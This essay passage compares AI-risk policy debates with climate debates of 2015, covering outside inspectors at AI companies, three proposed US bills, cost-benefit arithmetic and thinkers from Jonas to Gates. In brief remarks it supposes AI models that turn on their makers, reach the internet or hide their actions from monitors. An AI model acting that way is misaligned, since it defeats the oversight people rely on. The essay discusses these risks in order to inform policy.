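On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, much the same access as its own employees. It compared the six to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although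 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent can support outside inspection of AI companies as readily as someone who puts it at 10 per cent, since both benefit when an inspector finds an open route to the internet. Unlike banks, which can't send their examiners away, the AI companies invited their inspectors and could presumably stop inviting them.

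That would change under bills before Congress. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer described three proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much they would require in advance:

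| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside the companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

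None of them had become law by early December. Most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act would take a further 18 months to start.

### Set beside the climate argument of 2015

Cass wants to apply the lessons of climate policy to AI. This works only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter, and they are only partly alike.

By 2015 climate scientists agreed that people were warming the planet by adding carbon dioxide, which traps heat, to the air. A 2013 review found that 97 per cent of the papers that took a position attributed the warming to humans. Scientists still disagreed about how fast the warming would happen and how bad it would be. AI researchers have no comparable agreement, but they are more frightened. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent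 chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Views range from LeCun, who isn't worried, to Kokotajlo, who puts the risk at about 80 per cent. Climate scientists in 2015 argued over how many metres the sea would rise, and few would have put the chance of extinction anywhere near 10 per cent.

The pattern of who warns and who profits has almost reversed since 2015, when climate scientists warned of danger and fossil-fuel companies paid to spread doubt. By 2026, the leaders of AI companies were warning that their own products might end civilisation while continuing to develop them. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that might reach $2 trillion and $1 trillion respectively. Marcus thinks a decade of talk about doom has made them richer, but investors could also judge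 the companies by their sales, and he gives no way to separate the two influences.

Alexander's answer to this suspicion is mostly good. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the industry, and Kokotajlo risked about $2 million by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. But evidence of sincerity can't support Alexander's claim that every theory of a corporate motive is "clearly false".

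The AI debate's greatest disadvantage compared with the climate debate is in measurement. Climate scientists had thermometers, tide gauges and a theory that connected emissions to temperature. When some of them overused RCP8.5, others could compare it with actual coal figures and point out the problem within a decade. People can measure what an AI system is able to do, and they can count break-ins. But nobody can measure how likely a future system is to turn on its makers, which is what Pinker and Alexander disagree about. A mistaken estimate of 10 per cent, or of zero, could therefore go uncorrected for much longer than a mistaken forecast of 5 degrees of warming.

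Yet there may be less time to find the mistake. To apply Risbey's test of urgency, suppose Congress needs two years to pass something like the SAFE AI Act and the main measures begin 18 months later, for a total of three and a half years. Congress then has some time to spare on Hubinger's timescale of a decade, almost none on Coxon's, which ends around 2030, and decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. In 2015 estimates of how long the world had to act also differed, but all sides expected the damage to build up over generations, with many chances to change course. Oppenheimer's advice to "muddle through" was reasonable for a danger that grows slowly and in plain sight, but it is riskier for one that might grow quickly and out of sight.

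Party lines are still looser on AI than they were on climate change. Opinion has begun to divide by party, but Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party handles AI better, and two-thirds disapprove of Trump's performance on it. When a Republican senator brought a snowball to the Senate floor in 2015 to dispute global warming, he could be confident that most of his voters agreed with him, but a politician who dismisses the danger from AI can't be.

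Practical proposals advanced during the alarm both times. The Paris Agreement and the extended tax credits for wind and solar power came at the end of a year of repeated "last chance" warnings. Inspectors, a voluntary agreement on audits and three serious bills followed in the autumn of 2026, all within three months of Coxon's resignation. He does not deserve all the credit, since the break-ins came first and would have worried legislators anyway. But it is hard to find a measure that his warning, or Hubinger's, displaced.

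As with the Paris Agreement, the sticking point is that the AI companies' audits and inspectors rely on promises and publicity. The people who most openly oppose going further, such as Trump, say the existing courts are enough.

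## What a proportionate response is, and the case against splitting the difference

Outside inspection of AI companies goes further than Trump thought necessary, but not as far as Yudkowsky and Soares want, since they call for a halt. If inspection is good policy, it is because inspectors find dangerous faults at a reasonable price, not because it looks like a compromise.

### When a measure is worth its cost

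Write *p* for the chance of a disaster if nobody acts, *r* for the share of that chance a measure would remove, *L* for the loss, and *C* for the cost of the measure. The measure is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

This is the dam calculation with the cost of the spillway included, so the town has to decide whether saving nine lives justifies spending that much.

Now take a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, and two measures against it.

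| Cost of measure | Share of the risk removed | Expected benefit if the risk is 5% | Expected benefit if the risk is 30% | Worth buying if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | One-tenth | $50 billion | $300 billion | 1% |
| $1 trillion | One-half | $250 billion | $1.5 trillion | 20% |

Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 30 per cent should both support the cheap measure, so they don't need to agree on the number before adopting it. They will disagree about the expensive measure, even if both are reasonable, because it is worth its cost only if the risk is above 20 per cent. Only better evidence or a cheaper measure would help them agree.

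Their agreement on the cheap measure doesn't show that it is enough. If the risk is 30 per cent, the cheap measure lowers it only to 27 per cent, and the expensive measure would still be well worth its cost. A politician who passes the cheap measure and says nothing more is needed has in effect adopted the lower estimate without defending it.

People argue about *p* and seldom ask about *r*, although *r* matters just as much. If the cheap measure removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, it would be worth buying only if the risk were above 10 per cent, and someone who put the risk at 5 per cent would be right to refuse. But *p* and *L* don't affect the comparison between two measures against the same danger. The cheap one removes twenty times as much of the risk per dollar as the expensive one, which is a good reason to start with it.

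### Where extinction strains the rule

Nobody knows what value to give *L* if everyone dies. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80,000 trillion, or roughly 700 years of the world's present output. The trillion-dollar measure is then worth buying at any risk above 1 in 40,000, so people who put the risk at 5 per cent and people who put it at 30 per cent would agree on buying it.

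That result comes too easily. Regulators base their figure on what people will pay to make a small risk to themselves slightly smaller, and the whole world could not pay that amount for everyone at once. Counting future people makes *L* larger still. Treating the loss as infinite makes every measure pass, including measures that conflict with each other, which is the problem Boisvert raised about the Doomsday Clock.

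An insurer can rely on averages because it covers thousands of houses and survives the bad years. Humanity can't spread the risk of extinction in this way or recover from it. This may justify more caution than the formula implies, though it doesn't make anyone's estimate of *p* more reliable. Ranking measures by the risk they remove per dollar still works for extinction if somebody can estimate *r*, but hardly anyone can do that for AI.

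### Big bang, low bar

Dividing both sides of the rule by *r* × *L* shows that the larger the loss, the smaller the chance needed to justify a given expense. The philosopher Huw Price turned this into a slogan in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He wanted it to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that people would correct commentators who forget the principle.

Price's main example of forgetting is the 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger with the certainty that such stakes require, and he calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless". He doesn't claim that they were wrong about the likelihood. In his view, the burden of proof should be uneven. An emergency room sends many healthy people for heart tests because missing one heart attack is so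 harmful, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. On extinction, he thinks anyone who wants to set the worry aside, even an expert, has to meet the higher standard.

Price also cites the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers warned the evening before the launch that cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, and their managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, he suggests a standard closer to that of commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he treats even that as only a crude upper limit on the risk.

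The *Challenger* case is easier than most because waiting for warmer weather would have had so little downside. Price sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, but he says much less about how high the bar should be for spending a trillion dollars. No one can currently show that a new AI system has less than one chance in 10 million of ending the species. If regulators required that proof before allowing development, the standard would amount to a ban, whose drawbacks would have to be weighed against the risk.

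The usual objection to reasoning like Price's is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow by magic. You are almost sure he is lying, but however small a chance you give him, he can name a reward large enough that, by the formula, you should pay. If we give full weight to tiny chances of enormous outcomes, anyone can direct other people's spending by claiming that enough is at stake.

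Price accepts that this is a reasonable point, and that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. But he thinks it hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". That answers anyone who calls Hubinger's 10 per cent a mugging, but it is less effective against Pinker, who thinks such figures have almost no basis. Even when the risk is substantial, *r* can be tiny. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, and a campaigner wants $1 billion for a project with one chance in a billion of averting it, arguing that trillions of future lives are at stake. The project is still a mugging, even though the danger is likely enough to worry about.

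### In defence of doomsaying

Price wants people to take a small chance of disaster seriously while still treating it as small. Two other philosophers have come closer to defending catastrophism.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that the effects of modern technology reach further than anyone can foresee, and that people don't naturally fear for those who will live long after them. He concluded that they have a duty to cultivate that fear by imagining the worst. He called this a "heuristics of fear", because people discover what they value by noticing what they recoil from. His rule for conflicting forecasts was "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). He based it on the principle that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

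Jonas's rule needs no value for *p*. Bertrand Guillaume (2019) explains in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* that the mere possibility of the worst case is enough. That is an advantage when nobody can estimate the chance, but the rule gives no answer when each option comes with a prophecy of doom. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might prevent a climate catastrophe or cause one. A government that follows Jonas would need the probabilities to decide which catastrophe to fear more.

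The politics of the rule are also troubling. Jonas wondered whether an ecological crisis might require a benevolent tyranny, and whether its rulers might have to use what Plato called a noble lie, a falsehood told for the public good. Dinneen defends him by reading these passages as further attempts to frighten readers into changing voluntarily before they are forced to. If Dinneen is right, readers have to guess which of Jonas's warnings he meant literally, and a public that has to guess will start to take warnings less seriously.

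The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy (2022), in *How to Think About Catastrophe*, the English edition of a 2002 book, calls his position "enlightened doomsaying". He thinks people fail to act because they can't believe what they already know, and that more research won't fix this. He illustrates his remedy in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* with a parable by Günther Anders. Noah, tired of giving warnings nobody heeds, puts on mourning clothes and goes into town. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

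Dupuy takes seriously a contradiction in the parable. People will act only if they see the flood as a fixed part of the future, but if they then prevent it, it was never part of the future. He proposes that they agree on an image of what is coming that is "sufficiently catastrophic to be repulsive" and credible enough to make them block it, "barring an accident". He adds the last phrase to remove the contradiction. If prevention worked perfectly, the catastrophe would vanish from the future, and so would the reason to act. A very small chance of failure, which he writes as ε, keeps the catastrophe in the future. He insists that this is not just one branch among many possible futures, and his metaphysics is hard to accept. His practical advice is simpler. People should behave as though disaster always lies ahead, because their vigilance prevents it. *L'Horloge de la fin du monde* (Defilippi,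 2021) presents the Doomsday Clock as a working example, which fits because the hands stay close to midnight and never reach it.

*Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a philosophy paper on Dupuy, points out that his method depends on broad agreement. It warns that powerful people profit from the present course, and that their apparently total grip on the future could discourage everyone else from starting. The experiments on doom messages give a similar reason for doubt, since people who read the gloomiest climate text shared more but planted fewer trees. Dupuy cites an English researcher's observation that communities recognise a risk to the extent that they think solutions exist. This favours showing people a solution over persuading them that disaster is certain.

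Jonas's best defence of alarmists is that it would be unjust to mock them because things turned out well, since "to have been wrong may have been their merit". This is the preparedness paradox, and it often holds. But anyone who raised a false alarm can claim the same merit, so the claim needs a check, such as Quiggin's comparison with the countries that hardly prepared for the year-2000 bug.

### Witnessing for the middle

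Robert Socolow, a physicist turned engineer at Princeton, wanted moderates to be as forceful as the people at the extremes. In *Witnessing for the Middle to Depolarize the Climate Change Conversation* (2020), he used "witnessing for the middle" to mean raising the questions both camps neglect, so that people on the sidelines have a reason to join in.

Socolow's best example is from Florida in 1969. Developers wanted an international airport west of Miami, and environmentalists wanted to protect the water that flows to the Everglades. Socolow and a colleague drew attention to a different group of developers, who planned to build cities on the west coast and would need that water themselves. After these developers and other local interests objected, President Nixon decided against the airport, and the area became a nature preserve of 720,000 acres. "Middle" is a slightly misleading name for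 this outcome, because the environmentalists got nearly everything they wanted by finding allies with different motives.

Socolow weighs two dangers in climate policy. The planet may be more sensitive than scientists expect, which is a reason for stricter targets, but the remedies may also go wrong, which is a reason for gentler ones. He compares this with a doctor's duty to avoid both "overtreatment and therapeutic nihilism". He therefore wants much more research into how soon the worst effects could arrive, and conditions on every remedy. For instance, a government that pays landowners to store carbon in forests should forbid them to plant on farmland that people need for food.

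Socolow is strictest about nuclear power. He fears that civilian programmes give cover to weapons programmes and make nuclear war more likely, so he opposes any major expansion until international bodies control the nuclear fuel cycle, which probably means owning all uranium enrichment. The ecomodernists, who also think of themselves as pragmatists, put much of their hope in reactors. They and Socolow disagree about which danger is greater, and being moderate doesn't settle that. His condition is at least explicit enough for others to dispute, and they might fairly say it is so unlikely to be met that it amounts to a refusal.

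Socolow writes that his approach is no excuse for delay, and he doesn't want moderates to replace campaigners. He recalls from the Vietnam War protests that the war could end only when the near-left joined the far-left. He responds to the charge of playing safe by saying that building a middle is worthwhile if it clarifies the stakes, reduces hype and creates coalitions that get something done.

### Gates's memo

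Bill Gates, who has put billions of dollars into clean energy and global health, made a much more famous attempt at a middle position. *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025) appeared on 28 October 2025, two weeks before a UN climate summit in Brazil (Smith, 2025). It began by describing a "doomsday view" in which warming will soon decimate civilisation and nothing matters more than limiting it. Gates called this view wrong and blamed it for "diverting resources from the most effective things" people could do to improve life in a warmer world.

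Gates argues that poverty and disease threaten most poor people more than climate change does, and that the money to help them is shrinking. Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, will have 25 per cent less over the next five years than over the last five. He cites a University of Chicago study in which the expected economic growth of poor countries cuts projected deaths from climate change by more than half. He therefore wants governments to judge spending by how much it improves lives. The measures he supports include vaccines, hardier crops and research to eliminate what he calls the Green Premium, the extra cost of doing something cleanly, which is still over 100 per cent for jet fuel.

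Gates was blunter in conversation. *There's More Than Meets the Eye in Bill Gates's Climate Memo* (Worland, 2025) reports that he told journalists Gavi can save a life for about $1,000, and said, "I'll let the temperature go up 0.1 degrees to get rid of malaria." Stating the trade-off so plainly is useful, but nobody is offering that trade. Gavi lost money because rich countries cut foreign aid, and Gates doesn't show that they did so out of fear of climate change.

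The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made this objection a week later, in a discussion recorded in Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025). He said the world had spent about $2 trillion on clean energy in the previous year, mostly in middle-income countries, and that if the American government spent less on renewables, it would not send the savings to the poor. He accepted that some of the money the poorest countries now receive to cut emissions might do more good if spent on adaptation or disease. Gates's better example is development banks, which stopped financing fossil-fuel projects under pressure from their wealthy shareholders. He says this barely affected global emissions but made it harder for poor countries to borrow cheaply for power stations. If he is right, a climate goal did displace something practical, though he gives no figures.

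The other scientists in the discussion objected to Gates's opening. Katharine Hayhoe called it a "straw man", because she had never seen a paper predicting that climate change would make humanity extinct in the next century or two. She added that scientists say suffering grows with each tenth of a degree of warming, partly because warming worsens hunger and poverty, so these are not competing problems. Daniel Swain called the choice between the end of humanity and a manageable problem a "false binary", since much harm lies in between. The economist Gernot Wagner, in *How to Measure Climate Progress*, also thought Gates had begun with a straw man.

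They are right about scientists. Gates had a stronger case if he meant campaigners and politicians, and Swain conceded that some activists do treat climate change as the source of every problem. Gates himself predicted that civilisation will not end and that people will go on living well in most of the world. Worland found much of the memo hard to argue with but complained that it leaves out tipping points. By Price's standard that is a serious omission, because the unlikely outcomes may account for much of the expected loss.

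Donald Trump announced the next day, "I (WE!) just won the War on the Climate Change Hoax," and thanked Gates for admitting that he had been completely wrong. Gates called this a "gigantic misreading", according to Bluedot Living, and it was, since he had written that every tenth of a degree of warming prevented is hugely beneficial. In *Climate Gates*, the campaigner Bill McKibben thought that Gates should have expected it. *Scientists fume over Bill Gates climate memo* (Bravender, 2025) reported scientists' fear that the memo would send the wrong message just before the summit. That fear was therefore reasonable, but it doesn't justify keeping an accurate statement quiet. Koonin's colleagues took that approach to inconvenient findings, which left their opponents to make use of them. A writer who expects to be misquoted can instead change how the piece opens.

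Mike Hulme, whose complaint about alarmist language had provoked Risbey's test in 2008, was delighted with the memo. Hulme (2025), in *'Three Tough Truths About Climate'*, restated it in his own terms, writing that climate change is a real but relative risk and "not existential". He considers global temperature a poor target for policy and would put a wider set of aims first, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Those goals are worth having, but climate action is one of seventeen, so a government that adopts them must still decide how much to spend on it.

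### The charge of lukewarmism

Critics suspect that some moderates use moderation as a more polite way to do nothing. Ryan Cooper argued this in The Week in 2017, in *The terrible risk management of climate change 'moderates'*. He criticized "lukewarmism", the view that people are warming the planet but the results will be milder than environmentalists say. The columnist Ross Douthat had accepted the label for himself, and had taken most of his argument from two articles by Oren Cass, who now recommends muddling through on AI.

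According to Cooper, Cass took the IPCC's middle projection for sea level, a rise of about 60 centimetres by 2100, and argued that a much richer world could afford to deal with it. One economic model put climate damage in 2100 at $20 trillion, out of a world income of $510 trillion. Cooper says Cass then set the worse scenarios aside because nobody could attach a probability to them, remarking that "one can construct an apocalyptic scenario from almost any problem".

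Cooper's best reply is that Cass applied this standard to only one side. Nobody can attach a firm probability to eighty years of economic growth either, yet Cass counted on the growth and discarded the disasters. In the formula, he treated an unknown probability as zero. Cooper adds that the IPCC's range ran up to 98 centimetres, with about a 17 per cent chance of more.

Cass is partly right about apocalyptic scenarios, since a government can't prepare for everything a novelist could imagine. But it can distinguish an invented story from the collapse of an ice sheet, which specialists study and for which they can describe a mechanism. Lukewarmism isn't necessarily complacent either, because a person who has considered the whole range of outcomes and still expects mild results may be right. Cooper's objection is to looking only at the middle of the range and calling that moderation.

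People have raised a similar suspicion about those who are alarmed. The Breakthrough Institute's *A Response to Ezra Klein* offers a test of whether environmentalists believe their own warnings, which is whether they propose anything they wouldn't have wanted anyway. Those who predict catastrophe but reject nuclear power and carbon capture fail it. This is a good test, but it should also apply to the institute, which recommends cities, more productive farming and better technology, all of which ecomodernists would favour even if the climate were stable.

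### Why the midpoint is no guide

The belief that the truth must lie between two opposing views is a fallacy, sometimes called the argument to moderation. If one resident is certain that a dam will fail and another is certain that it won't, the midpoint is 50 per cent, even when engineers have put the risk at 2 per cent. In 2015, a person who split the difference between temperature records and some senators' claim that there was no warming would have concluded that the world was warming at half the true rate.

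A public that settles on the midpoint also rewards exaggeration. The midpoint between 5 and 30 per cent is 17.5, just short of the 20 needed for the trillion-dollar measure to pass. If the worried person announces 36 per cent instead of 30, the midpoint rises to 20.5 and the measure passes, though nobody has learned anything about the danger. The calmer person can reverse the result by announcing 3 per cent instead of 5.

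Gates seemed to enjoy the prospect of annoying both sides. He told the journalists that people who think the climate is unimportant would disagree with his memo, and so would people who think it is the only cause that matters. Their disagreement would show where he stands in the argument, but not whether he is correct, because a bad idea can also annoy both sides.

Averaging has some merit for estimates, but not for policies. Suppose again that a reader thinks a sceptic's estimate of 0.1 per cent and a researcher's estimate of 10 per cent are equally likely to be right. She should act on the average, about 5 per cent. That is half the researcher's figure and fifty times the sceptic's, so not knowing whom to believe leaves her much closer to the worried side than self-described agnostics usually suppose. But it doesn't follow that she should want half of whatever the researcher proposes, because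 half a precaution, such as half a spillway on a dam, may protect little better than none.

### Telling a practical position from an evasive one

Moderate language is easy to produce, so it is better to ask a self-described pragmatist for a named measure, its cost, and the conditions under which they would do more. In the town below the dam, the answers might go like this:

| What to ask for | A practical answer | An evasive answer |
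|---|---|---|
| A named measure | "Build the spillway." | "We need a balanced approach to dam safety." |
| A stated cost | "It will cost $20 million, and the school will have to wait." | "We have to be mindful of the taxpayer." |
| A condition for doing more | "If the wall shifts by five millimetres in a year, we drain the reservoir." | "We will keep the situation under review." |

Gates does well on measures and fairly well on costs, for which he gives a figure of $1,000 a life. He offers a loose condition, that innovation will matter even more if warming proves much worse than the models predict, but he doesn't say how much worse, or what governments should then do besides innovate faster. Socolow is weaker on costs and much stronger on conditions. The Breakthrough Institute writes that what matters is the "direction of travel, not destination", which makes it hard to say when progress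 would be too slow.

The condition for going further is the most revealing of the three, because a complacent person can name a small measure and its downsides without ever intending to do more. The condition has to be something people can observe, and it has to occur early enough for them to act before the disaster. "We will regulate AI when it becomes dangerous" fails on both counts. Someone who thinks outside inspection is enough for now could instead promise to support compulsory approval of new models if inspectors twice find one hiding its actions from the people who monitor it. They should also allow for the time a law takes to pass and come into force.

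People who are alarmed should also say what evidence would reassure them. A campaigner who wants a halt could name the test results, or the number of years without a serious incident, that would persuade her to support lifting it. If no result could persuade her, her estimate of the danger no longer depends on evidence, and the same is true of a sceptic whose mind no incident would change.
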